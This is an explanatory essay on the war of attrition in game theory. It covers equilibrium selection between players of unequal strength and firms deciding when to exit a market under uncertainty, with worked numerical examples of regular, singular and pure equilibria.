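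Myatt compares players by how likely they are to have very high valuations. The comparison uses the ratio f(u)/(1 − F(u)), which is the density of a player's valuation at u divided by the probability that it exceeds u. Player 1 is "stochastically stronger" if this ratio is lower for player 1 than for player 2 at high valuations, by a margin that does not vanish. A player with a higher maximum possible valuation is also stochastically stronger.

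Suppose the valuations are exponential with averages of 1 for player 1 and 2/3 for player 2. Player 1 is 2.7 times as likely as player 2 to have a valuation above 2, and about 150 times as likely to have one above 10. Player 2 still has the higher valuation in two contests out of five. Myatt shows that as a deadline moves further away, player 2 almost always concedes immediately, whatever its valuation. The same happens as either stubbornness or the share of its own plan that the winner pays for shrinks to zero.

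The exponential example shows how this comes about. From the formula for the stopping rates, the valuations y_1 and y_2 at which the two players quit at the same moment satisfy

y_1 = K y_2^1.5

for some constant K. With a deadline, there is a valuation u* above which a player stays to the end to collect half the prize. It is the same for both players, because half a prize of a given value justifies the same wait for either. The two quitting valuations must therefore meet at u*, which gives

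y_1 = y_2 √(y_2/u*)

A later deadline raises u*, because fighting to the end takes longer and only a higher valuation justifies it. As u* grows, a player 2 with a given valuation outlasts fewer player 1s. A threat to fight for a very long time is believable only from someone who may value the prize very highly, and player 1 is far more likely to value it that much.

Exit is close to immediate only when the deadline is very distant. The table gives the chance of winning for a player 2 whose valuation is the median, about 0.46. Myatt reports the figure for a deadline of 10, and the others follow from the same equations.

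| Time limit in weeks | Player 2's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 3% |

With this valuation, player 2 has the higher valuation 37 per cent of the time, so even a limit of ten weeks puts it at a clear disadvantage. The effect then grows slowly, since halving player 2's chance takes a limit about sixteen times as long, and a limit of 10,000 weeks is nearly two centuries. With a limit of ten weeks, player 2 gives up after about eight hours. Myatt accepts that for realistic changes the weaker player's exit is rapid rather than instant, and advises users of the model to ask which of the changes are present and how large they are.

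Uncertainty about a player's valuation can also make that player the stronger one. Suppose that player 1's valuation follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and player 2's has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3. Player 2's valuation is lower on average, but it exceeds 16 about once in 260 contests, whereas player 1's does so about once in a billion. Player 2 is therefore the stochastically stronger player, and in the limit player 1 gives up at once. A newcomer whose valuation is highly uncertain could thus drive out an incumbent with more to gain, so a player may benefit from keeping its rival unsure of its valuation.

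Immediate exit fails if the highest possible valuations are finite and equal. Let player 1's valuation be spread evenly between 5 and 10 and player 2's between 2 and 10. In the selected equilibrium, player 2 leaves at once with probability 23 per cent. Otherwise the two fight, and a player 2 with a valuation of 5.9 holds out as long as a player 1 with a valuation of 7. Player 2 looked weaker at the start, but by staying it gained a reputation for stubbornness that player 1 had no opportunity to earn. Myatt regards equal upper limits as an unusual case, but the pattern is the same as with stubborn players whose valuations are known. The weaker side sometimes exits at once, and if it stays, it fights harder than the stronger side.

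### Would evolution choose the stronger player?

Biologists ask which behaviour could persist in a population, since animals do not work backwards from deadlines. Under Selten's 1980 theorem, randomising cannot be evolutionarily stable in a wide class of contests between animals with distinct roles. So if a territory's owner values it at 10 and an intruder values it at 5, the population can drift away from the crossed rates. But the theorem does not imply that the animal with more to gain wins, and the extreme equilibrium in which one side never concedes is not stable either.

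The result changes when valuations are private. Nalebuff and Riley show that each valuation then has a single best waiting time, so every equilibrium in their continuum is evolutionarily stable, even those in which the group that values the prize less is the more aggressive one. They suggest that such equilibria could explain pecking orders in which lower-ranked animals occasionally mount serious challenges. Which equilibrium a species ends up with may depend on its history.

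### If the weaker player leaves at once, why do contests last?

Economists use the war of attrition to explain costly delay, but Myatt concludes that if the weaker player leaves at once, as in his result, the model predicts no delay. One of his examples is Alesina and Drazen's model of budget crises, in which two social groups each hold out for the other to bear most of the new taxes. They assume that the groups look alike to each other. Myatt thinks real groups seldom do, so he expects faster agreement. He cites Britain after the First World War, where, according to Alesina and Drazen, the dominance of the Conservatives led to a rapid settlement on terms that suited their voters.

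He suggests that a weaker player might still fight if fighting reveals something about relative strength. Two firms in a price war, for example, may learn from their early results which is more profitable. The firm that looked weaker at the start then has a reason to stay until those results arrive, in case they reverse the ranking. In the classic game, players learn only from the fact that the opponent has not yet left.

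Delay can also persist without new information if the chance of stubbornness is small but does not approach zero. Real negotiations often drag on, so *Reputational Spillovers* treats this chance as a fixed feature of the contest. With values of 10 and 9 and a 1 per cent chance of stubbornness on each side, player 2, the weaker player, leaves at once 37 per cent of the time. In the other 63 per cent of contests, player 1 concedes slightly faster than player 2, and every flexible player has left by about week 41. Player 1 wins two thirds of all contests, but slightly less than half of those that get past the start.

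Kornhauser and colleagues' objection is therefore strong when it concerns who wins overall. If the players are clearly unequal and about equally likely to be stubborn, it is hard to defend an equilibrium in which the weaker one usually wins. But the changes that select immediate exit do not alter the crossed rates when a contest with known values continues, and they favour the weaker player if that player is much more likely to be stubborn. Payoffs that move at random pose a more severe challenge to randomising. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2021) finds that, with such payoffs, only pure-strategy equilibria remain if the players would get different payoffs from leaving.

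## What do random payoffs do to the stopping rate of equal players?

The result in *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information* concerns players who would get different payoffs from leaving. If they would get the same payoff, there is still an equilibrium in which both randomise. Each player's stopping rate is still the rival's cost of waiting divided by the rival's prize, except that the cost is now an expected cost. There can also be long periods in which the probability that either player concedes is zero, even though waiting loses money.

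### Two firms in an uncertain market

The usual example is a market that two firms share, where demand rises and falls unpredictably. *Exit in Duopoly Under Uncertainty* (Murto, 2004) studies the order in which such firms leave. Décamps and colleagues use a version with simple payoffs, in which each firm earns a profit of X per unit of time while both stay. A firm that quits sells its assets for a liquidation value l. The survivor then earns mX, where m is greater than 1, until it also quits and collects l. Both firms can see X at every moment.

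Profit follows a geometric Brownian motion:

dX = bX dt + σX dW

Here b is the average growth rate, σ is the volatility and W is a Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. Processes like X are called diffusions. Over a short interval dt, X grows by a fraction b dt on average, with a standard deviation of σ√dt. Since √dt is much larger than dt when dt is small, chance affects X far more than the trend does over such an interval.

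The numbers below use l = 1, m = 2, b = 0.15, σ = 0.3 and a discount rate of r = 0.8. Décamps and colleagues use almost the same values to simulate share prices. A discount rate of 0.8 would be implausibly high for one year, but if one period is a decade, it corresponds to 8 per cent a year. A firm with a profit rate of X = 0.5 then earns 5 per cent of its liquidation value a year. Over the next year, X will rise by less than 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

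A firm that sold its assets could earn interest of rl = 0.8 per period on the proceeds, so staying earns less than leaving whenever X is below 0.8. Jan-Henrik Steg's *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* presents the same trade-off as an accounting loss. There, a firm earns revenue X, pays a running cost c, and gets nothing for its assets when it leaves. Leaving saves c forever, which is worth c/r, so this is the same game with l = c/r.

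### When to leave a rival who never will

Suppose first that the rival is stubborn. The firm can then only choose how far to let the market fall before it leaves. If it stays for ever, it expects profits worth X/(r − b). If it plans to leave when X first falls to some level y, it is worth

X/(r − b) + (l − y/(r − b)) (X/y)^ρ

At y, the firm exchanges its remaining profits, worth y/(r − b), for l. The factor (X/y)^ρ discounts this gain for the time that X will take to reach y, and for the chance that it never does. The exponent is negative:

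ρ = 1/2 − b/σ² − √((1/2 − b/σ²)² + 2r/σ²)

Choosing y to maximise the firm's value gives the stand-alone threshold:

x* = (ρ/(ρ − 1)) (r − b) l

With these numbers, ρ is about −5.5 and x* is about 0.55, well below 0.8, the level below which staying loses money. Expected growth explains the drop from 0.8 to 0.65, where the expected profits from staying for ever are worth exactly 1, the same as the firm's liquidation value. The option value of waiting explains the rest. At X = 0.6, staying for ever is worth only 0.92, but the option to sell its assets later if the market does not recover raises the firm's value to 1.02, so it stays.

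The survivor's problem is the same, except that it earns mX instead of X. It therefore closes when mX falls to x*, which happens at X = 0.28. Above that level, a firm alone in the market is worth

V_m(x) = mx/(r − b) + (l − x*/(r − b)) (mx/x*)^ρ

and below it the firm is worth l. The prize for outlasting the rival is V_m(x) − l. It disappears at 0.28 because even a monopolist would rather close.

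### The rate at which equal firms quit

In a Markov-perfect equilibrium, each firm's behaviour depends only on the current value of X and is optimal from every value of X. *Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition* proves that such an equilibrium exists under weak assumptions if players may randomise, and gives an example that has none in pure strategies.

Suppose that X lies between 0.28 and 0.55 and that both firms are randomising. Waiting costs a firm rl − x per unit of time, which is the interest it gives up minus the profit it earns. Dividing this by the prize, as before, gives each firm's stopping rate:

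λ(x) = (rl − x) / (V_m(x) − l)

| Profit X | Cost of waiting | Value of being alone | Prize | Stopping rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.25 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 28 |

With a period of ten years, the stopping rate rises from 3.6 per cent a year at the threshold to 16 per cent a year at X = 0.4. A worse market makes waiting more expensive and winning less valuable, so a firm will stay only if its rival is more likely to leave.

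Above 0.55 neither firm quits, because each is worth more than l even if its rival never quits. Between 0.55 and 0.8 the firms earn less than the interest on their liquidation value, but the possibility of a recovery alone compensates them. *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* calls this equilibrium symmetric, and Décamps and colleagues call it regular because the firms quit at a finite rate throughout an interval of market conditions.

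The main difference from the game with known payoffs is that the payoff from conceding can recover after it falls. *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* assumes that this payoff falls throughout, so a player who misses the best moment can never get it back. In a random market, it may be sensible to accept a small loss today to keep the chance of a recovery.

Steg's general theorem separates the two kinds of loss. It starts from the most that a player could expect by conceding at the best possible time against a stubborn rival, a quantity that probability theorists call the Snell envelope. While waiting is worthwhile, this amount neither rises nor falls on average. Once the player waits too long, it starts to fall, and D(t) measures the expected loss that has built up by time t. In a game where following is always better than leading, each player's distribution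 of stopping dates is

G(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ dD(s) / (F(s) − L(s)))

If payoffs are known and fall steadily, dD is −L′(s) ds, which gives the earlier formula. In the exit model, measured in current money, dD is (rl − X) ds when X is below 0.55 and zero otherwise.

### An expected cost

In the exit model, the cost of waiting for the next instant is known, because both firms can see X and l is fixed. The randomness affects the value of winning and the point at which the firms start to randomise. In other games the payoff from conceding itself jumps about from moment to moment. Its path then has no slope, and the earlier formula, which divides that slope by the prize, has to use the expected change instead. Steg and Thijssen (2015), in *Quick or Persistent?*, compare waiting and conceding over a short interval and obtain

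λ(t) dt = −E[dL(t)] / (F(t) − L(t))

where E[dL(t)] is the expected change in the leader payoff, given everything the players know at t.

Steg and Thijssen (2023), in *Strategic investment with positive externalities*, apply this to two firms with a single investment opportunity between them. The firm that invests gets a reward Y after paying a cost I, and the other gets a side benefit X after paying a cost C. Both X and Y follow geometric Brownian motions. In their numerical example, I is 15, C is −5 (a further benefit), the discount rate is 10 per cent and Y grows by 8 per cent on average. We can treat both rates as annual.

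Suppose that X and Y are both 150. A firm that invests now gets 150 − 15 = 135, while the other gets 155, so the prize for waiting is 20. A firm that delays loses 13.5 a year in interest but can expect Y to grow by 12, so the expected cost of waiting is 1.5 a year. Each firm therefore invests at a rate of 1.5/20, or 7.5 per cent a year. With the example's volatility of 40 per cent, Y typically moves by about 17 in a month, while the expected cost of waiting that month is about 0.13. Luck therefore accounts for most of a firm's gains or losses while it waits, and its willingness to wait depends on an average loss too small to detect from a few months of results.

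If Y rises far enough relative to X, investing becomes better than being left behind, and the war of attrition turns into a race. A firm that ignored this possibility would not consider investing until Y reached about 142. Steg and Thijssen prove that the possibility of a race makes waiting costly at a lower Y, whatever the value of X. The formula for the rate uses only the current expected cost and the current prize, but the conditions under which it applies depend on what might happen later.

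### Randomising that stops and restarts

With known payoffs, the players can work out in advance when they will be randomising. In the exit model the firms randomise only while X is in the range from 0.28 to 0.55, and X may leave this range and return to it many times. Suppose that it follows this path:

| What the market does | Chance that a given firm would have quit by the end | Chance that both firms are still there |
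|---|---|---|
| Two years near 0.5 | 10% | 80% |
| Five years above 0.55 | 10% | 80% |
| One year near 0.4 | 24% | 58% |

No firm exits during the five good years, because each would rather keep its option. When X falls back, the firms again exit at the rate set by its current level, regardless of how long they have already fought. Exit therefore becomes likely after long or deep slumps, not simply after a long time, which matters for forecasting when the contest will end.

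When the diffusion X reaches 0.55, the boundary between randomising and waiting, it crosses that level infinitely often in the next instant, so the contest does not divide into the separate phases that the table suggests. The probability of having quit still has a definite value, because it depends on the total time X has spent at each level within the range.

As X approaches 0.28, the prize shrinks to zero and the stopping rate rises without limit. Near 0.28, the prize is proportional to the square of X's distance from that level, so the rate rises fast enough that one firm is certain to quit before X reaches it. If the contest begins with X at or below 0.28, both firms quit immediately.

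An unlimited rate does not always end the contest. In Steg and Thijssen's investment game, the rate also becomes infinite as the race approaches, but the prize shrinks only in proportion to the distance to the race. They prove that the firms may reach the race without either conceding. They simulated 5,000 paths from a market with X = 150 and Y = 50. Every path passed through a period of attrition, but 12 per cent ended during one and 88 per cent in the race. On average, the firms spent about 8 per cent of the time in conditions where they might concede.

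### What more uncertainty changes

Higher volatility makes the option to wait more valuable, so the firms tolerate a worse market before they start to randomise. The table varies only σ.

| Volatility σ | Firms randomise between | Rate at X = 0.5 | Rate at X = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 and 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 and 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 and 0.44 | 0 | 1.2 |

At X = 0.5, raising the volatility from 0.1 to 0.3 hardly affects the stopping rate, because the cost of waiting is the same and the prize is almost the same. At a volatility of 0.6, the players stop randomising. A firm may therefore exit a calm market while firms with the same current profits in a more volatile market stay until profits fall further.

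Requiring strategies to depend only on X also removes a source of multiple equilibria. When payoffs are known, one player can concede at time zero with any probability below one. Suppose instead that a firm quits with probability 20 per cent whenever X = 0.5. Once X reaches 0.5, it returns there infinitely often in the next instant, so the firm is certain to quit at once. Décamps and colleagues prove that a strategy that depends only on X can make a firm quit for certain at some levels of X, but at the others the firm must quit gradually or not at all. A firm could still randomise once at the start of the contest, but its strategy would then depend on the date as well as on X.

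### Why the chance of winning adds nothing

In this equilibrium, each firm's value is exactly what it would be if its rival were stubborn. Suppose a contest begins at X = 0.8 and a firm plans to leave when X first falls to 0.55. The rival never quits above 0.55, so under this plan the firm cannot win and gets its stand-alone value of 1.25. Once X reaches 0.55, the firm is indifferent between leaving and staying, so staying longer cannot raise its expected payoff.

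In the pure-strategy equilibrium where one firm leaves at 0.55 and the other stays, the firm that leaves is again worth 1.25 starting from X = 0.8, but the one that stays is worth 1.34. At the moment of exit, their values are 1 and 1.70. When both firms randomise, each is worth 1 at that point, so the whole prize of 0.70 is lost. They don't have to agree on who will leave, but each gets the loser's payoff.

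Steg shows that the firms can base their agreement about which of them leaves on any event that both have observed by the time X reaches the threshold, even one that is irrelevant to profits. They might, for example, agree that firm 1 leaves if X has ever exceeded 2, and firm 2 otherwise. Each firm would prefer to be the one that stays, so they still disagree about which rule to use.

As when payoffs were known, a more profitable monopoly does not help firms that randomise, because the longer wait offsets the larger prize. If the survivor earned four times X instead of twice, the prize at X = 0.5 would rise from 0.54 to 2.08. Each firm would then quit at a rate of 0.14 per period instead of 0.55, but would still be worth 1.

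If the two firms had publicly traded shares, the share prices would stay at 1 throughout the range of profits in which the firms randomise. At X = 0.5, a shareholder would receive dividends of 0.5 per period. The rival's possible exit would add an expected gain of 0.55 × 0.54 ≈ 0.3, for a total equal to the required return of 0.8. If the rival left, the share price would jump to 1.54. Décamps and colleagues call the flat price a stark prediction that is unlikely to match the data.

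This equilibrium exists if the firms share both thresholds. Firms that are not identical can share them, for example if one has twice the profits and twice the liquidation value of the other. But if their profits are the same and their liquidation values differ even slightly, the thresholds differ and this equilibrium does not exist.

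## Can unequal players still randomise when payoffs are random?

According to *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information*, the exit model has only pure Markov-perfect equilibria if the two firms get different payoffs from leaving, however small the difference and however little the market fluctuates. The firms would then not fight a costly war in equilibrium, because one would leave as soon as the market fell to a certain level.

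Décamps and colleagues confirm that unequal firms cannot both quit at a finite rate over a range of market conditions, but show that a firm can still randomise at a single level of X.

In this version of the exit model, firm 1 can sell its assets for only l_1 = 0.97, while firm 2 can still get l_2 = 1. The other numbers are the same as before. A firm's stand-alone threshold is proportional to its liquidation value, so the thresholds are now 0.534 for firm 1 and 0.551 for firm 2. Firm 1 has the lower threshold, so it is the more enduring player. Changing the volatility moves both thresholds but leaves them 3 per cent apart.

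### Why the firms cannot share a range

Suppose both firms quit at finite rates, each over some range of X. The two ranges must be the same. Where firm 1 randomises, its value is 0.97, the amount it gets by leaving. At X = 0.5 it earns 0.5 per period, but could earn 0.776 in interest by selling its assets. Only the chance that firm 2 will leave can make up the 0.276 shortfall, so firm 2 must also be quitting at that value of X. The same argument applies to firm 2.

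Neither firm quits while X is above the top of the shared range, so neither can win until X falls to the top, where each firm's value is only its liquidation value. A firm starting above the range therefore gets exactly what it would get by leaving at the top against a rival that never quits. But it could always leave at its stand-alone threshold instead, which is the best exit point against such a rival. So the top would have to be at both firm 1's threshold, 0.534, and firm 2's, 0.551, which is impossible.

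If the top of the range were at 0.551, firm 1 would get 0.970 by leaving there but at least 0.972 by waiting until 0.534, even if firm 2 never left. If the top were at 0.534, firm 2 would get 1 by leaving at 0.551 but only 0.998 by waiting until 0.534. These differences are small, but in an exact equilibrium neither firm could gain anything by changing when it leaves.

Economists often call this condition smooth fit. If a firm chooses its exit point well, the curve of its value against X meets its liquidation value without a corner. Above the shared range, each firm's curve meets it smoothly only at the firm's own stand-alone threshold. Like the argument above, the proof by Décamps and colleagues compares values instead of slopes, and it reaches the same conclusion.

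### Why known payoffs are different

Unequal players can randomise in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, where payoffs follow a known path. For example, if X stays at 0.5 for ever, a monopolist earns 1 per period, which is worth 1/0.8 = 1.25. Firm 1 loses 0.276 per period by waiting and would gain 0.28 by winning, so firm 2 must quit at a rate of 0.99 per period. Firm 2 loses 0.3 per period and would gain 0.25, so firm 1 must quit at a rate of 1.2. As usual, each firm's quitting rate depends on its rival's payoffs. Since X never leaves 0.5, the firms never face the conditions at the top of a range.

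A market that falls along a known path has a top, but it passes each level only once. Suppose that waiting starts to cost firm 2 money slightly before it starts to cost firm 1 money. Firm 1 can quit with a probability of, say, 10 per cent on the date when its own losses start, which may persuade firm 2 to wait until then. After that date, both firms can randomise at finite rates.

With any Brownian noise, this solution fails because X returns to the level infinitely often, so firm 1 would be certain to quit at once.

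### The pure equilibria

In the simplest pure equilibrium, firm 2, the less enduring firm, leaves first, when X falls to 0.551. Firm 1 plans to stay until X falls to 0.267, the level at which it would close even as a monopolist. Firm 2 would close as a monopolist at 0.275, so it would gain nothing by outlasting firm 1. It therefore does best to act as if firm 1 will never leave. This result extends to random payoffs the order of exit that Ghemawat and Nalebuff found in declining industries.

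When the firms are nearly equal, there is also an equilibrium in which firm 1 leaves at 0.534 because firm 2 never will. Firm 2's threat to stay is weak between 0.267 and 0.275, where it would rather close even if it had the market to itself. Staying there costs it nothing only if firm 1 is certain to leave immediately, so if firm 1 might stay by mistake, firm 2 should close.

Murto's 2004 study of exit excludes equilibria with this weakness, but finds that the more enduring firm can still leave first if its exit region has a gap. With the numbers used here, firm 1 leaves when X is below about 0.267 or between about 0.288 and 0.534, but stays in the gap between those ranges. Firm 2 leaves when X is about 0.279 or below.

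In the upper part of the gap, each firm has a reason to wait for the other to leave. Firm 1 hopes that X will fall to 0.279, where firm 2 leaves, while firm 2 hopes that X will rise to 0.288, where firm 1 leaves. If the market starts in good condition, X never falls to this range with both firms present, because it first reaches 0.534, where firm 1 leaves.

The order of exit therefore remains uncertain even when both firms play pure strategies, but the level of X at which one of them leaves is certain. If X starts high, the contest ends as soon as X falls to 0.551 in the first equilibrium and 0.534 in the others.

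### Randomising at a single level

*Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* calls the conclusion that only pure equilibria exist "unwarranted", because it considers only some of the ways to randomise. Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti prove that any strategy that depends only on the current X has two parts. One is a set S of levels at which the player concedes for certain. The other is a measure μ, which describes how strongly the player tends to concede at each of the remaining levels. Until X enters S, the probability that the player has not yet conceded is

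exp(−∫ L_t^y μ(dy))

where L_t^y is the local time that X has spent at level y by time t.

Local time is needed because a diffusion X spends zero total time at any single level y, even though it visits y infinitely many times. The time X has spent in a narrow band around y, divided by the width of the band, approaches a positive number as the band shrinks. Local time is this number multiplied by the variance of X per unit of time at y.

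In a pure strategy, μ is zero and the player simply leaves on reaching S. If μ is spread smoothly over a range, the player quits at a finite rate throughout it, as equal firms do in the regular equilibrium. The third possibility is to concentrate μ on one level y with a weight a. The probability of not having conceded is then

exp(−a L_t^y)

This falls only when X is at y. Décamps and colleagues call such strategies singular and show that they are limits of more familiar ones. For example, a firm might quit at a high finite rate when X is between 0.529 and 0.539, and never otherwise. If the band narrows and the rate rises in proportion, the strategy approaches one that randomises only at 0.534. The earlier argument excludes every strategy with a band from exact equilibrium, but it does not exclude their limit.

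### Why the chance of conceding depends on the square root of time

A market that moves in small steps shows how a singular strategy works. Suppose X starts at 0.534 and moves up or down by 0.001 at a time. With a volatility of 0.3 and a period of ten years, X moves once every 3.4 hours, or 214 times a month. On average, it is at 0.534 about 12 times in that month, counting the start. If firm 1 quits with probability 0.78 per cent each time X is there, it has roughly a 9 per cent chance of quitting during the month.

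If the steps are a tenth as large, X is at 0.534 ten times as often, so Firm 1 must quit with a tenth of the probability at each visit to keep the monthly chance about the same. A singular strategy avoids certain exit, even though a diffusion returns infinitely often, because the chance of quitting at each visit shrinks to zero as the number of visits grows.

Four months contain four times as many moves as one month, but only about twice as many returns to 0.534, because X has more time to wander away. The number of returns grows with the square root of the number of moves. For a short interval dt after X touches the level x, the chance of conceding is therefore approximately

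aσx √(2dt/π)

Here σx is the volatility of X at that level. Firm 1's equilibrium weight, found later, is a_1 = 7.8, which makes this chance almost exactly √dt. The table compares it with the chance for a firm that quits at a finite rate of 3.6 per cent a year, the rate for equal firms at their threshold.

| Time after X touches the threshold | Chance of quitting, singular strategy | Chance of quitting at 3.6% a year |
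|---|---|---|
| Hour | 0.34% | 0.0004% |
| Day | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| Month | 8.5% | 0.3% |

Under the singular strategy, the chance is only about five times as high over a day as over an hour, even though a day is 24 times as long. Most of this chance comes right after X touches the level, before X has had time to move away.

### Building an equilibrium for unequal firms

Décamps and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which firm 1 randomises at one level and firm 2 plays a pure strategy. Three numbers describe this equilibrium, and we can find them one at a time.

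Firm 1 randomises at the highest level of X at which either firm might quit, so it cannot win while X is above that level. The argument about the top of a range therefore applies to firm 1, and the level must be its stand-alone threshold, x_1* = 0.534. Firm 2 does not randomise there, so its own threshold need not equal that level.

**The level at which firm 2 quits.** When X is at 0.534, firm 1 must be indifferent between leaving and holding out until firm 2 quits at some lower level y. That requires

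l_1 − x_1*/(r − b) = (V_m(y) − y/(r − b)) (x_1*/y)^ρ

where V_m is firm 1's value as a monopolist. The left-hand side is how much better it is to leave now than to share the market for ever. The right-hand side is how much better it is to win at y than to go on sharing, discounted for the time that X takes to fall to y and the chance that it never does.

The solution is y = 0.410. At that level, firm 1 is worth 1.275 if it wins. Firm 1 would leave for certain at 0.534 if firm 2 planned to hold out beyond that level, and would not leave at 0.534 if firm 2 planned to quit earlier.

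The weight a_1 that firm 1 puts on quitting must make 0.410 firm 2's best exit point. Firm 2 will stay past its own stand-alone threshold of 0.551 only if firm 1 may leave first, and a higher a_1 makes it willing to hold out longer.

At X = 0.410, firm 2's value is 1 and smooth fit makes its slope zero. These two conditions give a value of 1.249 at X = 0.534. If firm 1 quits there, firm 2's value jumps to 1.647, a gain of 0.40. Firm 2's value peaks at X = 0.534 because that is where firm 1 might quit.

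The peak is a sharp corner. Just below 0.534, firm 2's value rises by 3.32 per unit of X. Just above, it falls by 2.89 per unit. Over a short interval, X moves away from 0.534 by an amount proportional to √dt, so the corner causes an average loss proportional to √dt. The chance of winning has to compensate for that loss, which is possible because it is also proportional to √dt. A finite rate would give a chance proportional to dt, which is far too small over short intervals. The two sides balance when

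a_1 × (gain if firm 1 quits) = ½ × (slope below − slope above)

Here the right-hand side is ½ × (3.32 + 2.89) = 3.1, and dividing by 0.40 gives a_1 = 7.8. Over one day, X moves away from 0.534 by about 0.002 on average. If firm 1 stays, firm 2 loses about 0.0066 from this move, which is equal to the value of an approximately 1.6 per cent chance of gaining 0.40.

As in the game with known payoffs, each firm's behaviour depends on the other's payoffs. Firm 1's indifference determines when firm 2 quits, and firm 2's choice of exit point determines how likely firm 1 is to quit. The table shows each firm's value while both remain.

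| Profit X | Value of firm 1 | Value of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 (just before firm 2 quits) | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| 0.45 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.15 |
| 0.534 (firm 1 may quit) | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.28 |

At 0.534, firm 1 is in the weak position, since it is worth no more than its assets. If it stays and the market worsens, by 0.45 it is worth more than firm 2, which is now close to the level at which it must quit. If the market then recovers to 0.534, firm 1 is the weak one again. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Décamps and colleagues attribute delayed concessions to these reversals, because the weaker firm hopes the market will move in its favour.

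### When does this equilibrium exist?

Décamps and colleagues prove that the equilibrium exists if the two liquidation values are close enough, the market grows on average (b > 0), and a monopolist earns sufficiently more than a duopolist. Their simulations suggest that the last condition is unnecessary in a growing market. If the market shrinks on average, monopoly profits must instead be below a limit that rises with volatility.

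"Close enough" can include quite large differences. With l_2 = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the equations still have a solution for l_1 as low as about 0.77. The regular equilibrium, in contrast, disappears if l_1 is 0.999.

Identical firms can also play the singular equilibrium. If both have a liquidation value of 1, one randomises at 0.551 and the other quits for certain at 0.42. The firms must then agree on who plays which role, which they don't need to do in the regular equilibrium because both behave the same way.

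Unequal firms can have a similar problem. In another equilibrium of our example, firm 2 randomises at 0.551 and firm 1 quits at 0.42. If firm 2 never quits at any lower level, this equilibrium has the same weakness below 0.275 as the pure equilibrium in which firm 2 is stubborn. The equilibrium in which firm 1 randomises avoids this weakness, because firm 1 can plan to quit for certain from 0.267 downwards, by which point firm 2 will already have quit.

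### Who gains from randomising?

When equal firms play the regular equilibrium, neither gains anything from the chance of winning. In the singular equilibrium, only one firm gains nothing from that chance when the contest starts in good conditions. The table gives our unequal firms' values at X = 0.8.

| What happens as the market declines | Value of firm 1 | Value of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 2 leaves at 0.551 | 1.338 | 1.250 |
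| Firm 1 leaves at 0.534 | 1.247 | 1.319 |
| Firm 1 randomises at 0.534, firm 2 leaves at 0.410 | 1.247 | 1.276 |
| Each firm faces a stubborn rival | 1.247 | 1.250 |

Firm 2 gains from the singular equilibrium, although it is the less enduring firm. It gains by staying down to 0.410 instead of leaving at 0.551, as it would on its own. Firm 1 has the lower stand-alone threshold but gets only its stand-alone value. This resembles the odd result for players with known payoffs, in which the player with more to gain concedes sooner.

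Both firms would accept a switch from the singular equilibrium to the pure one in which firm 1 leaves at 0.534. Firm 1 would be no worse off, and firm 2 would gain about 0.04 because it would win for certain instead of sometimes fighting on. That difference is the loss from attrition, and *The Absence of Attrition in a War of Attrition under Complete Information* concludes that attrition should not occur. The singular equilibrium is better for firm 2 and worse for firm 1 than the pure equilibrium in which firm 2 leaves first.

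For identical firms, the singular equilibrium is better than the regular one. At their common threshold of 0.551, each firm is worth 1 in the regular equilibrium. In the singular equilibrium, the firm that randomises is still worth 1, but the other is worth 1.24. Less of the prize is lost because one firm does not have to be indifferent across a range of market conditions.

### More than one level

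Both firms can randomise in equilibrium. Décamps and colleagues prove that, if the stand-alone thresholds differ, each firm can then randomise only at isolated levels of X, at least while X is above the levels where one firm quits for certain. The highest randomisation level is the stand-alone threshold of the firm that randomises there, and the levels below it alternate between the firms.

Suppose firm 1 randomises when X is at 0.53 or 0.45, and firm 2 never quits between these levels. If X starts at 0.50, firm 1 would lose money while it waited for X to reach either level, and could then expect only its liquidation value. It would do better to quit at once, so firm 2 must have a level between 0.45 and 0.53 at which it might quit.

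Firm 2 cannot have two such levels without one of firm 1's between them, because the same argument would apply to it. Each firm therefore goes through periods of strength and weakness, as in the example with one randomising firm.

In the exit model, the sequence of levels at which firms randomise comes to an end. Either firm can have the lowest level, and below it the rival quits for certain. In other models the levels can continue downwards without end, so neither firm is ever certain to quit. This requires that neither firm would ever want to close as a monopolist, but in the exit model each would eventually rather sell its assets, even as a monopolist.

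If the thresholds are equal, the firms can randomise either at isolated levels or at finite rates over a range. Décamps and colleagues admit that they have added equilibria to a game that already had too many. They argue that the mixed equilibria which survive small differences between the players share a common structure, even though the theory does not predict which one the players will choose.

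### Does a Markov-perfect equilibrium always exist?

Solving for an equilibrium in one model does not show that other models have one. Until 2024, some of the available theorems produced equilibria that could rely on threats a player would not carry out. The others covered only pure strategies and needed extra assumptions, such as that a player would always rather have the follower payoff now than later. The exit model meets this assumption, but not every war of attrition does.

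Christensen and Schultz (2024), in *On the existence of Markovian randomized equilibria in Dynkin games...*, prove that a Markov-perfect equilibrium exists whenever following is at least as good as leading, subject to technical conditions. Their proof starts with simpler games in which players can concede only at finitely many levels of X. Each of these games has an equilibrium by a standard fixed-point theorem. Christensen and Schultz then add more and more levels and show that a sequence of these equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original game.

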